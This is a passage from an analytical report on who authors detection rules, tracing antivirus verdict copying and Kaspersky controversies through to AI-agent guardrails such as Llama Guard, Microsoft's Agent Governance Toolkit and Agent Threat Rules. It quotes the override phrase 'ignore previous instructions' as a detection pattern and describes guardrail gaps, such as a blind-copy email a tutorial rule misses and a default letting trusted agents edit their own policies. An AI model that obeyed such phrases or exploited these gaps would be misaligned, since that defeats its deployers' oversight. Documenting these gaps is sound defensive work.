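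Engines can also agree on a wrong verdict. Zhu and colleagues created 80 harmless programs and disguised their code with commercial tools that malware authors use and that legitimate companies also use to protect their software from copying. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least some of these programs, and about a quarter flagged more than 70 per cent of them. The engines made almost no mistakes on 156 undisguised harmless programs. All 80 disguised programs came from two originals, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Still, many vendors apparently made the same mistake of treating disguise as a sign of malice, and adding more of their engines to a vote would not correct it.

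The same study shows that even a customer who could read every rule in a closed product on their own computer would not have the whole policy. For 36 of the engines, the researchers also installed the desktop version, and each one gave a different verdict from its VirusTotal counterpart on some of the test malware. Thirteen of the desktop versions gave different results once the researchers connected them to the internet, which means that the vendors' servers contributed to the verdicts.

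### Clean files with false labels

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, gave the best-known demonstration of antivirus companies copying each other's verdicts. *On the way to better testing*, published on its research site Securelist, describes how a German computer magazine asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for one clean file. The magazine uploaded the file to VirusTotal, and some months later more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky then repeated the test for journalists visiting Moscow in January 2010. It created 20 clean files, added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 several times. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged the ten files.

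Kaspersky accepted that some of these detections probably came from other vendors' aggressive heuristics. Its account omits the results for the ten files it had left alone, which would have shown how many flags appeared without its influence. Copying is still the most likely explanation for many of the detections, given their speed and number. Kaspersky also admitted that other scanners' verdicts had sometimes influenced its own. It put most of the blame on cheap product tests that marked a vendor down for failing to flag what its competitors flagged, and a researcher from rival ESET agreed in Securelist's *Cascading false positives*.

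Dr.Web ran a similar experiment without planting a false verdict. Sharov told KrebsOnSecurity that the company sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said openly that they were clean. Seven products flagged them immediately, and a week later half of the products did so, although Dr.Web had never flagged them. Sharov thought it unacceptable that companies relied on products that just followed others.

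Vendors have a reasonable case for following one another's verdicts. Kurt Wismer, commenting on the KrebsOnSecurity article, argued that vendors who really worked together would divide up the files, and that making everyone repeat the analysis is the opposite of collaboration. No vendor could examine all the new files that appear each day. But dividing the work only helps if each verdict comes with enough evidence for others to judge it, and a label alone on VirusTotal does not show whether an analyst studied the file or another program copied the answer.

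Someone later exploited this trust on a larger scale. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals* carries an August 2015 Reuters report in which two anonymous former employees accused Kaspersky of sabotaging competitors for more than ten years. They said engineers took an important file found on many computers, inserted malicious code and sent the altered copy anonymously to VirusTotal. Other vendors would rightly flag the copy, but if their rules were too broad, they would also flag the clean original on customers' machines. The former employees named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets and said that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks to punish imitators.

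Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said someone had tricked its own products in the same way in 2012. Sharov doubted the story too. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the one incident it described in detail, in which Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined printer software in March 2013.

There is much stronger evidence that the attacks happened than there is about who carried them out. Microsoft's head of anti-malware research said the team had found thousands of good files that someone had altered to look bad. AVG's former chief technology officer said such files came in waves, about four a year for four years, until early 2013. Leading vendors met privately in Berlin that October to discuss the problem. Security executives told Reuters that companies had since become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict. AVG said its trouble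 ended after it set up filters for the altered files and improved its engine.

Vendors still copy one another's verdicts, though. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025), from an Austrian testing laboratory, reports that vendors dispute its false-alarm findings by arguing that a file must be malware because other vendors detect it. The laboratory calls this "copycat behaviour we increasingly observe", but its *False Alarm Test March 2024* (2024) contains the same sentence, so the remark is weak evidence of a recent increase.

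### Potentially unwanted programs

Some disputed files are not malware. A potentially unwanted program is software that a vendor considers objectionable, although it may do what its maker claims and the user may have agreed to install it. Typical examples are browser toolbars, advertising software and installers that add other companies' programs. Palo Alto Networks' "greyware" is a similar category. An antivirus product can recognise such a program with the same kind of hash or byte pattern that it would use for a worm. Deciding whether the program deserves to be blocked is harder, and this makes the rule close to a conduct rule.

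Antivirus vendors publish criteria for deciding which software is unwanted. Microsoft's cover software that shows advertisements inside other programs, installers that offer unrelated software and, for business customers only, programs for downloading torrents. Even a single vendor can therefore treat the same program as unwanted in one setting and acceptable in another.

A software maker can argue against published criteria, but a vendor can still stretch them. AV-Comparatives lists reasons that vendors have given for flagging programs it considers clean. They include the lack of an option to close the program from the Windows system tray, availability only in a language such as Chinese, and problems with unrelated software from the same company many years earlier. The laboratory often rejects such reasons, and says that vendors who applied them consistently would at some point flag almost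 all clean software. Few users would expect their antivirus product to remove a program because it is hard to close, even if they disliked it.

Labelling a program potentially unwanted can severely harm its maker, and some makers have sued over the label. Keeping the rules for unwanted programs separate from the rules for malware reduces the problem for customers. ClamAV keeps its signatures for potentially unwanted applications in separate databases and leaves them off by default, so an organisation has to opt in before the engine enforces them. A vendor that mixes unwanted programs and malware in one list makes that choice for its customers, who may not notice that there was a choice.

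Criminals use Mimikatz, but so do security testers hired by companies to attack their own networks. ClamAV classifies the file as a trojan, which is a sensible default for most organisations but wrong for a tester's laptop. An exception for the tester is a permission rule, which the organisation has to supply.

### Governments and the rule author

Whoever writes the rules can also leave one out on purpose. In October 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and a coalition of other organisations and security experts wrote to the main antivirus vendors. They asked whether the vendors had detected government surveillance software, whether any government had asked them to ignore it, and what they would do if one did. The vendors that replied, including ESET, F-Secure, Kaspersky and Trend Micro, said they had detected such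 software, had never been asked to ignore it and would refuse if asked. Others did not reply by the deadline.

Outsiders cannot check these answers directly. A missing detection looks the same whether the vendor suppressed it, overlooked the malware or never received a sample, and a company under a secrecy order might have to deny that the order exists. The best available check is competition between vendors in different countries. If one vendor ignores a government's malware and another flags it, VirusTotal shows the disagreement. Sharing verdicts spreads false positives, but it also makes a deliberate omission harder to hide, as long as at least one engine reaches its own verdict.

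In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security gave federal agencies 90 days to start removing Kaspersky's products. It cited ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, Russian laws that could compel the company to help intelligence agencies, and the broad access to files that antivirus software needs.

An incident that became public that autumn showed why this access mattered. According to Kaspersky, in 2014 its software detected malware from the Equation Group, which researchers widely associate with the US National Security Agency, on a home computer in the United States. The software uploaded an archive for analysis, and an analyst found that it contained the malware's source code and documents with classification markings. The company said that Eugene Kaspersky ordered the archive deleted and that no third party received it. Press reports citing unnamed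 officials said that Russian intelligence had used Kaspersky's software to search for American secrets, which the company denied knowing about. Even by Kaspersky's account, ordinary sample collection had brought secret files to a company in Moscow. An agent guardrail may routinely receive conversations, customer records and the contents of emails, so its vendor's handling of data deserves at least as much attention as an antivirus vendor's.

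In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. New sales had to stop in July and updates at the end of September, after which existing copies would become steadily less effective. The department argued that Russia could use the company to collect sensitive data, install malicious software or withhold updates, and that no safeguard short of a ban would be enough. Kaspersky replied that the decision rested on geopolitics and theoretical concerns instead of a thorough evaluation of its products. The ban was mainly a judgement about what Russia could make the company do, and did not depend on published proof that Kaspersky had tampered with its software.

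Kaspersky had tried to answer such doubts by opening its work to inspection. It set up its first review centre in Zurich in 2018 and later added others. At these centres, governments and business customers can examine its source code, updates and detection rules. They can also compile the code and compare the result with the software the company distributes. This is more than most vendors offer. A skilled reviewer could find a hidden function, an unjustified detection or a rule that collects documents because they contain certain words, and the risk of being caught should deter a vendor from planting one.

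But a review covers the product on a particular day, and the rules change constantly. To rule out a malicious update sent to one customer, an inspector would need a record of everything the vendor had sent that customer and a way to confirm that the record was complete. The source code also can't show what employees do with uploaded files, or which detections the company decided not to write. And an inspection doesn't change the laws that apply to the company, which were the US government's main objection.

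Kaspersky's departure from the American market showed how much an antivirus company can do through its update channel. In September 2024 it moved its US customers to UltraAV, another firm's product. Kaspersky had emailed customers about a coming change, but some reported that their antivirus software had disappeared and that UltraAV had been installed without their permission.

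## Who writes the rules for AI agents today

Kaspersky's customers knew which company wrote their rules, though most couldn't read the rules themselves. It is often less clear who wrote an agent guardrail's rules, because a single policy may combine harm categories from the maker of a guardrail model, sample rules from a toolkit, a security vendor's detectors and restrictions that the deployer added. Established suppliers of intrusion rules have not always covered agents. A developer writing on DEV Community looked for Suricata rules against attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, found none in either Emerging Threats ruleset, and wrote 646.

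### Harm categories built into guardrail models

A guardrail model is a language model that its maker has trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. OpenAI explains that, traditionally, people label thousands of examples according to a written policy, and the model learns from the labels without seeing the policy. A deployer can read the list of categories, but the boundary of each category depends on how people labelled the examples.

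Meta wrote the categories for its first Llama Guard model, released in 2023. Later versions use a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for AI benchmarks, and the third version adds Meta's own category for the abuse of tools that run code. A company that disagrees with the MLCommons list can join the consortium and argue for a change, but that option is of little help to a person whose message Llama Guard has blocked.

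Alibaba also avoided writing a new list for *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), an open guardrail model. Its developers worried that a new proprietary standard could introduce biases, so they adopted the taxonomy of S-Eval, a safety benchmark with nine broad dimensions and 28 categories. Alibaba researchers had created S-Eval with Zhejiang University, so the choice was not fully independent.

Some of the 28 categories, such as malicious code, are close to attack rules, but others are conduct rules. "Social ethics" covers cheating and "extreme selfishness", and "social disruption" covers incitement to "illegal assemblies". A demonstration may be illegal in one country and lawful in another, and the category doesn't specify whose law applies. Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, wrote its own taxonomy for *SingGuard*, with eight dimensions, 27 categories and more than 80 narrower types of risk. One dimension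 covers agent safety and another covers animal abuse.

Language models did much of the labelling at both companies. Alibaba had one model label each example and a stronger one check the label. It sometimes dropped examples from public datasets when its models disagreed with the original human label. Such disagreements affected about 10 per cent of the data. Ant Group had several models judge the unlabelled and disputed examples, and kept only those on which the models agreed. Dropping examples in this way makes the training data more consistent, but it removes many of the borderline cases on which people would most want a say.

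Deployers can change either model's categories by writing new instructions, without retraining it. However, in Ant Group's tests of changed rules, *SingGuard* was right only 74 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for a general-purpose model. *SingGuard*'s developers warn that guardrail models can learn to give certain content a fixed label, which a new policy in the prompt may not override. The author of the original policy may therefore keep some influence after a deployer rewrites it. A narrow policy is also risky, because *SingGuard* may label a harm safe if no active rule covers it.

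Meta, Alibaba and Ant Group pay for this work and publish their categories, but not every labelling decision. Only a deployer can change the categories in use, so a user or outsider who objects has to persuade the deployer.

### OpenAI's policies for teenagers

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies content according to a written policy. An application's developer supplies the policy along with the content, and can read the model's reasoning afterwards. This makes the policy visible to developers, but it also leaves the drafting to them, and they may never have written one. OpenAI later acknowledged that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules.

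In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* offered developers six ready-to-use policies covering graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods and services. Most concern what a chatbot writes, but the last could apply to an agent that shops for a teenager.

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, and everyone.ai, which works on AI and children, were outside advisers. They helped to decide what content to cover, how to structure the policies and how to treat difficult cases. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any payment to either of them. The advisers regarded the result as incomplete. Mathilde Cerioli, chief scientist at everyone.ai, called content policies an important first step, and the organisation wrote a further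 policy on exclusivity and overreliance. Those risks can develop over many conversations even if no single message breaks a rule.

OpenAI released the policies through ROOST, a non-profit that supports open-source safety tools. Anyone can read them on GitHub, comment, or submit their own. A parent or researcher can point to the exact sentence they disagree with, which they couldn't do if a category were defined mainly by labelled examples. But a correction protects teenagers only in applications whose developers adopt it.

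OpenAI calls the policies it recommends to other companies a starting point and says they do not reflect the full extent of its internal policies. Outsiders can judge these recommendations, but they can't compare them with everything OpenAI enforces on its own products.

### Sample rules in Microsoft's toolkit

In April 2026, Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, free software that checks an agent's actions before they run. It comes with sample rules for database attacks, prompt injection and attempts to gain extra privileges. In *Agent Governance Toolkit*, mosiddi (2026), a Microsoft employee, gives an example policy that requires two people to approve, within 30 minutes, any action whose name starts with "delete_". The rule would stop a call to "delete_user_record" until both had agreed, but it would miss a tool called "remove_user" that did the same thing. Only the deployer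 knows what its tools are called and whether two approvers will be available at night.

Microsoft says its samples "must be reviewed and customized" before production use, and it warns against treating any built-in ruleset as exhaustive. In principle, that makes the deployer responsible for the final policy. But even Fox-IT relied on vendors to test the rules it bought, and companies with less expertise will probably run some of Microsoft's samples unchanged.

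The toolkit also gives each agent a trust score out of 1,000, and by default an agent with a score of 900 or more can modify policies. A hurried reviewer could overlook this default. Deployers can change the threshold, and they should probably look at it early, since it allows an agent to help write the rules that restrict it.

The code and samples are public, and anyone can report a bug or contribute a rule. Microsoft's employees run the project, but the company's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes agent governance as "too important to be controlled by any single vendor" and sets out a plan to move the project to a foundation. Later that month, in *Proposal* (2026), the project's creator, Imran Siddique, asked the Open Source Security Foundation to accept it as an early-stage project.

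### Rules drawn from a company's own documents

A deployer that writes its own rules can have a model write the first draft. Tiffany and colleagues' method writes a new policy for each task, based on the user's request. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) describes a system that writes one policy for a whole application, based on its developers' existing documents. Kholkar and Ahuja work at Pure Storage, a data storage company, and tested the system on real internal projects.

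The system works in stages:

1. A language model reads the product requirements, technical designs and code, and picks out sentences that set a security limit.
2. It sorts each one into one of four groups: inputs the agent should accept, inputs it should refuse, outputs it may produce and outputs it must not produce. A second model checks the result.
3. The system adds examples from the documents and rewrites everything as a plain-language policy.
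4. Security engineers approve the policy, reject it or ask for changes.
5. A smaller model applies the policy to the agent's inputs and outputs.

One rule limits a human resources agent to resolved cases from the company's case portal. No outside vendor could have written that rule, because it depends on what the company built the agent to do. The system links each rule to its source, so an engineer who doubts a decision to block an action can look up the sentence behind it. The rule's real author may be a product manager who wrote that sentence without expecting software to enforce it.

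To test the first stages, security engineers wrote reference policies for the human resources agent and for one in a security operations centre. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53 per cent of the requirements for the first agent and 19 per cent for the second. No other model found more than 18 per cent for either. Yet Kholkar and Ahuja report that the engineers deployed both policies after minimal changes, and that this saved them time.

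These results are hard to reconcile. The scoring may have been strict about what counted as a match. Reviewers can also easily overlook missing rules while correcting the ones in front of them. Newer models should extract more rules than o1, which dates from 2024, but reviewers would still need an independent way to notice what was missing.

Enforcement was also imperfect. GPT-4o correctly classified 73 per cent of 100 test inputs for the human resources agent and 70 per cent for the other. Gemma 3 1B, a much smaller model, scored 40 and 42 per cent. Kholkar and Ahuja argue that GPT-4o's accuracy is useful in a first filter that sends doubtful cases to a person. That accuracy would be frustrating in a guardrail that blocked automatically, since GPT-4o misclassified more than a quarter of the test inputs.

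Very little about such a policy is public. Pure Storage's documents are confidential, and the researchers could not release them in full. The deployer pays the engineers who review the rules, and an employee or customer who objects to a rule has to take the objection to that same company.

### Closed detectors and their new owners

Commercial guardrail vendors usually tell customers what a detector is for without publishing how it works. Customers can still test one. In December 2025, the vendor CalypsoAI added a way for customers to run a package of its detectors on prompts they have labelled themselves and download every verdict. The results are useful evidence for a complaint, but the vendor decides whether to change the detector.

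CalypsoAI's *Release notes* (2025) for July announced detectors for the EU AI Act. Such detectors enforce the vendor's interpretation of the law, and a customer would need to read the law to check that interpretation. The same release included a set of attacks for testing AI systems. The company's AI agents had researched, written and packaged them, which people on its threat intelligence and research team used to do. These attacks probably influence what the vendor's next detectors look for, although they are not rules themselves.

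In 2025, established security companies bought many of the specialist vendors. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, F5 bought CalypsoAI, Check Point bought Lakera, and CrowdStrike bought Pangea, whose technology went into the guardrail that checks Copilot Studio agents. Snyk, which sells security tools to programmers, bought Invariant Labs. The buyers have long experience shipping detections to customers and handling complaints about false positives, but they also tend to keep their rules closed, as the antivirus industry does.

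Customers' subscriptions pay the people who write the rules, so a vendor has a reason to fix a detector that annoys its customers. Outsiders whose domains or tools the detector flags don't have this influence over the vendor.

### Agent Threat Rules

Agent Threat Rules (ATR) is the closest to an open, shared ruleset for agents. Anyone can use, change or sell its rules under the MIT licence. Its documentation, reproduced in Socket's *agent-threat-rules*, compares it to Sigma, a shared format for rules that search computer logs, and YARA, a pattern language for malware. The project had about 450 rules in mid-2026, nearly all of them attack rules. In a breakdown of 421 of the rules, 277 were classed as prompt injection or agent manipulation, and eight as excessive autonomy, which includes unauthorised financial actions.

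The documentation illustrates the format with rule ATR-2026-00001, which matches the phrase "ignore previous instructions", with or without "all", and rates a match as high severity. The rule comes with an example sentence it should match and a harmless one it should not match, about ignoring a typo in a previous message. It would also match a news article that quoted the phrase while explaining prompt injection, so a deployer whose agent reads security news might need an exception.

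Every rule must include at least one example of each kind, and a rule the project marks as stable needs five. Any engine that follows the specification must report a rule's identifier and severity with each match. Someone who disputes a block can then find and read the rule, which Copilot Studio's interface and most commercial products don't guarantee.

Adam Lin, who is based in Taiwan, is the project's only maintainer and has the final say on its rules. Anyone can propose a rule by filling in a form with the type of attack, a description and one example. A bot turns the form into a draft proposal and submits it to the project's code repository. The contributor can then write the detection pattern or leave that to the project. People can also report false positives and ways to evade a rule.

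Lin plans to hand control to a nine-seat steering committee and to submit the format to OASIS Open, a standards body. In late May 2026 the committee did not yet exist, and the project labelled its new governance documents proposals. Until that changes, a company that thinks a rule is unfair to its product has to appeal to the person who accepted the rule.

AI tools can also prompt new rules. In May, an AI coding agent working on Microsoft's toolkit wrote tests that assumed ATR would detect two newly disclosed flaws in Microsoft software. ATR added two rules the same day, though they matched only two of the four test cases. According to Lin's documentation, this was not an endorsement by Microsoft's security team.

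**Funding.** The *Agent Threat Rules* fundraising page on Open Collective describes the work as "one maintainer's nights and weekends". After the appeal for sponsors opened in May 2026, the page showed one contributor and a balance of zero. Monthly sponsorships range from US$5 to US$5,000. Lin estimates that $2,000 a month would cover basic costs, including a minimal stipend, and that $8,000 would pay for a second maintainer. According to the page, the main risk corporate sponsors raise is the project's dependence on one person.

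Larger companies can instead sign a contract, for roughly $20,000 to $200,000 or more a year, that gives them a named contact, a 24-hour response for updates about serious vulnerabilities, and rules written jointly with the company and credited to it. The rules remain free for everyone, but a sponsor's problems would get attention first, and Lin would have to judge complaints about rules that a paying partner had helped to write. The public ledger shows who has paid but doesn't remove this conflict of interest.

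Companies add themselves to ATR's list of adopters, and Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* notes that entries appear without the maintainer's prior approval. There is better evidence for the four main integrations, because ATR gives the number of the accepted pull request (a proposed code change) for each one. An accepted pull request shows that a project took the code, but not that anyone relies on it. ATR's descriptions also tend to make the integrations sound larger than they are.

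ATR reports that Microsoft accepted 15 ATR rules into its toolkit on 13 April 2026 and a 287-rule expansion on 26 April. ATR describes this as production use at Microsoft, although Microsoft called the toolkit a public preview that month. Microsoft's launch articles do not mention ATR, but they were published before 13 April.

The Cisco integration is also narrower than the project's description, "Shipped in Cisco AI Defense", suggests. The rules went into Cisco's *Skill Scanner*, a free tool that inspects packaged instructions for agents before anyone uses them. Skill Scanner can optionally use AI Defense, which is Cisco's commercial product. Lin's account places the integration in version 2.2.0. Cisco's description of the earlier version 2.0.11 is consistent with that, since it mentions built-in and custom rules but not ATR.

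MISP, an open-source platform where organisations share information about threats, lists ATR in its own catalogue of labels, which confirms that it has adopted ATR. Analysts can attach these labels to a report about an attack, but the labels do not block anything.

According to ATR, Gen Digital, which owns Norton, Avast and AVG, accepted the rules into a project called Sage on 11 May. Help Net Security repeated this, but the main evidence is still the pull request that ATR cites. This evidence does not show that Norton's antivirus product enforces ATR's rules.

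Other signs of use are mixed. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, cites three of the rules in *Agent Threat Rules (ATR)*, part of its AI governance framework. It lists the licence as Apache 2.0, while ATR's own documentation lists it as MIT. devops-actions' *ATR Scan* (2026) found no public code repositories using ATR's automated GitHub check in April. The fundraising page claimed more than 23,000 downloads in 30 days, whereas Socket showed 633 in a week for the main package. Those figures may cover different periods and packages, and may include downloads by automated systems, so neither is a count of users. The ATR project had also proposed eight more integrations, including ones with NVIDIA, IBM and Meta projects, but these were still awaiting a decision in May.

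ATR therefore has modest adoption and depends heavily on one unpaid person. The project is unusually frank in publishing its test results, in which recall ranges from 100 per cent on several collections of attacks to zero on two others. Lin told Help Net Security that every rule had passed its own tests, even in the evaluations with the lowest recall.

### Cisco's own open rules

Cisco, which already employs the people who write the official Snort rules, has since released a rule language of its own. *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October that Project Quarry is for attacks that emerge only from a sequence of harmless actions. In an example from Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA*, an agent is allowed to read a file of passwords and to send a request to an outside address, but Quarry raises an alert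 if it sends the request within four steps of reading the file.

That rule would be hard to express in ATR's text patterns, which mostly inspect a single message or file. Cisco's researchers can write the general sequence, but a deployer would still have to specify which files are secret and which outside addresses its agent may contact. Quarry's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and modify the code. Quarry has an advantage over ATR because a large company pays its developers, but that company can change its priorities.

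Cisco has given up some control over another set of rules, CodeGuard, which helps AI coding agents write more secure programs. Techzine's *Cisco open sources Foundry Security Spec for CISO-ready agents* reports that Cisco made CodeGuard open source in October 2025 and donated it to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, the following February. The coalition operates under OASIS Open, the standards body that Lin hopes will take on ATR. Cisco's *Announcing Foundry Security Spec* describes how a team of AI agents can use the same rules to search existing software for flaws. If the agents confirm a flaw that no rule covers, they record the gap so that it can lead to a new or revised rule.

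## How rules move between products and what happens when several apply

A free ruleset, such as Cisco's CodeGuard, helps only people whose products can run it. Security teams faced this problem long before AI agents. Many use a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs and searches them for signs of an attack. Each SIEM has its own search language, so a company that switches SIEMs, or merges with a company that uses a different one, has to rewrite its detection rules.

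### Sigma and YARA

Sigma, the shared format for log searches, lets an author write a rule once for many SIEMs. SigmaHQ, the project behind it, offers more than 3,000 free rules and compares Sigma's role for logs to Snort's for network traffic and YARA's for files. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) explains that a Sigma rule specifies the kind of log to search, the values to look for, any exclusions and the condition that combines them. A converter turns the rule into a search for Splunk, Elastic, Microsoft Sentinel or another SIEM.

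Sigma also has "placeholder" rules, which get their final meaning only when someone converts or uses them. An outside author could write a rule about administrator accounts and leave each organisation to supply the account names. Snort's `$HOME_NET` is similar, since each organisation sets its value.

YARA rules describe text and byte patterns in a file. They need less translation because products generally run them with YARA's own engine, so the text of the rule can stay the same.

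A converted Sigma rule can be valid and still find nothing, because the new system may not collect the logs it needs or may use different field names. A common format also leaves out some of what individual products can do. According to *RulePilot* (2025), Sigma rules rely mainly on matching a single pattern, while rules written for one vendor's product can do more. Sigma does have correlation rules, which link several events, but they are useful only if the target product can also link events.

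Rules that count events are easy to damage in conversion. *ARuleCon* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,492 conversions between five vendors' languages, without Sigma as an intermediate step. One example is a Splunk rule that raises an alert when a single address has more than five failed logins. A language model converted it for Google's Chronicle but dropped the grouping by address. The new rule was valid, but it counted all failures together, so six employees who each mistyped a password once would set it off. In another example, a conversion to IBM's QRadar lost a 30-minute time limit and put the threshold in the wrong place. This made the rule invalid, which is less dangerous because someone will probably notice it.

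Xu and colleagues built a converter that uses the target vendor's documentation and compares the old and new rules on artificial logs. Most of its output was valid, although the share fell to 77 per cent for rules going from Splunk to QRadar. Using GPT-5, the converter scored between 52 and 81 per cent for preserving details such as thresholds and time windows, depending on the pair of products. The score is based on comparing text, so rules that express the same logic differently may score lower.

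Agent Threat Rules can export its rules to Sigma, so a SOC can look for prompt injection with the SIEM it already has, but only after the agent has acted.

### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Agent developers have a similar problem. LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and other toolkits each attach guardrails differently, so a company that uses two toolkits has to write the same policy twice. Microsoft designed the Agent Control Specification (ACS), part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, to remove this duplication. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft ACS Adds Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) reported on it in early June.

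The program that hosts the agent can ask ACS for a verdict at eight points: startup, user input, before and after each call to the model, before and after each tool call, the final output, and shutdown. ACS puts the host's data into a standard form, which contains:

- the point at which the check takes place
- the item to check, such as a tool's inputs
- a snapshot of the wider context, such as earlier tool calls and approvals
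- results from any classifiers or model judges
- for a tool call, the tool's name and security labels

The policy then returns a verdict of allow, warn, deny or escalate. "Warn" lets the action proceed but records a warning. "Escalate" sends the action for approval, and the host must block the action if there is nowhere to send it. The version in Microsoft's toolkit adds "transform", which changes the item, for instance by removing a tracking number from an email. If the policy fails to run, ACS denies the action. By default, Copilot Studio allows the action if a guardrail doesn't respond in time.

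Microsoft's worked example is the email agent that must not write to anyone outside the company. A configuration file, called a manifest, tells ACS to check the tool `send_email` before it runs and says which policy to use. The policy is in Rego, the rule language of an open-source project called Open Policy Agent. Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* prints a full version, in which this condition identifies an outside recipient:

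`endswith(input.policy_target.value.to, "@example.net")`

If the agent tries to write to partner@example.net, the condition is true. ACS returns "deny" with the reason "external_recipient_blocked", and the host doesn't send the email. An email to customer@example.com goes through. In its announcement of ACS, Microsoft shows a Python program and a Node program loading the same manifest and getting the same verdict. Both programs use the same engine, so the example shows that a rule can move between programming languages, but not that another company's engine would return the same verdict.

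The tutorial's rule is also much narrower than its description. It blocks one domain and allows every other address by default. Because it checks only the "to" field, it would have allowed the blind copy to the "hacker" address in the Copilot Studio example. The rule may have been simplified for teaching, but people copy tutorials, and because the format is portable, every product that uses the rule will have the same gap.

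IBM and KPMG tried ACS before its release, and Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* page includes endorsements from security companies such as Zscaler. But ACS is still in public preview, and endorsing it doesn't commit a vendor to publishing its own detectors in this form.

### Formal rules and plain-language policies

Rego is a formal language, and so is Cedar, which Amazon developed. An engine evaluates a formal rule by fixed steps, so the same rule and input always give the same verdict. ACS accepts both languages but doesn't translate between them. An ACS policy can also use a score from a classifier or a model judge, and Microsoft promises the same verdict only if those scores are also the same.

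*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) measured how much verdicts under the same plain-language policy vary between models. Developers write policies of this kind for gpt-oss-safeguard. Four small models judged records of what agents had done, and pairs of models agreed on between 63 and 88 per cent of cases. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so models would probably disagree less in ordinary use.

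They also reworded the policy, and three people checked that each new version kept the original meaning. Moving the exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1 per cent of a model's verdicts, beyond the changes seen when the same question was simply repeated. This is awkward for guardrails because exceptions are what a deployer is most likely to add. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no extra changes from rewording, but it still gave different verdicts about 6 per cent of the time when asked the same question twice.

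The models' verdicts depended on the policy's content. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32 and 71 per cent of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe.

How much models agree also depends on what they have to decide. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), two models agreed on 94.9 per cent of yes-or-no verdicts about whether an answer had complied with a request, but gave exactly the same harm score only 63 per cent of the time. A deployer who replaces the model behind a guardrail may therefore need to set its thresholds again. With finer categories, even a single model can be inconsistent. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that one small model, given three wordings of its instructions, put only 75.1 per cent of about 2.5 million outputs in the same category all three times.

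One possible reason is that models fill the gaps in a policy with their own default behavior. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) compared how four models described their own safety rules and found that all four gave the same type of rule for only 5 of 45 categories.

Some guardrail models hardly respond to a new policy. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested models on five image policies, ranging from one that permits almost everything to one that forbids a kiss. Llama Guard scored 100 per cent on the most permissive policy and zero on three of the others, which is what would happen if it called nearly every image safe.

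Formal rules avoid this problem where the condition is simple enough to define exactly. In one of Microsoft's own tests, a defensive prompt reduced an agent's violation rate from 8 to 6 per cent, while a Rego rule protecting sensitive customer records reduced it to zero. Nobody has a comparable formal rule for "misleading financial advice", so conduct rules will often have to stay in plain language.

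### When a vendor's rule and a deployer's exception conflict

Even formal rules can conflict. Different authors' intrusion rulesets barely overlap, which gives customers a reason to use several, and the same may well be true of agent guardrails. Conflicts can also arise within one short policy. The policy in Microsoft's tutorial has a second rule, which removes tracking numbers from emails. If an email to partner@example.net contains a tracking number, one rule returns "deny" and the other returns "transform". Rego treats two different values for one verdict as an error, and ACS denies anything it can't evaluate. The email is correctly blocked, but the recorded reason would be a runtime error instead of the outside recipient.

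Rule writers can avoid such accidents by choosing in advance how to resolve conflicts. Suppose a vendor's rule blocks email to any domain less than 30 days old, because attackers often use new domains. The deployer has just hired a supplier whose domain is two weeks old and has added an exception for it. The agent now tries to email the supplier.

| Method | Which rule wins | Result |
|---|---|---|
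| Deny-overrides | Any rule that denies | The guardrail blocks the email |
| Permit-overrides | Any rule that permits | The agent sends the email |
| Priority order | The rule with the highest rank | The agent sends the email if the exception ranks above the vendor's rule |

Deny-overrides protects against careless exceptions, but a deployer can't correct a false positive by adding a rule and has to change the vendor's rule or switch it off. Permit-overrides lets the deployer add an exception, but that exception would also override a rule that blocks the supplier's domain because it has been hijacked. A priority order can handle both cases by ranking the exception above the rule about new domains and below the rule about known criminal domains. Whoever sets the ranking then has as much influence as the people who wrote the rules.

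Policy languages resolve conflicts between rules in different ways. According to *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026), Cedar always uses deny-overrides, meaning a rule that denies an action overrides any rule that permits it, while XACML, an older standard for access rules, attaches a combining method to each set of policies. In Rego, policy writers can write the logic for resolving conflicts into the policy itself.

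The Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* allows only one policy at each of its eight points. According to the ACS documentation, the toolkit merges manifests from different sources before the engine receives them. If a vendor and a deployer both want to check tool calls, someone has to combine their conditions in one policy and decide whose rule prevails.

Guardrails that run one after another amount to deny-overrides, whatever method each uses internally. Once one product has blocked an email, the next can't send it. The deployer's exception in one product doesn't affect the others, so the supplier may stay blocked until someone finds every product with a rule about new domains.

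### Obligations and exemptions

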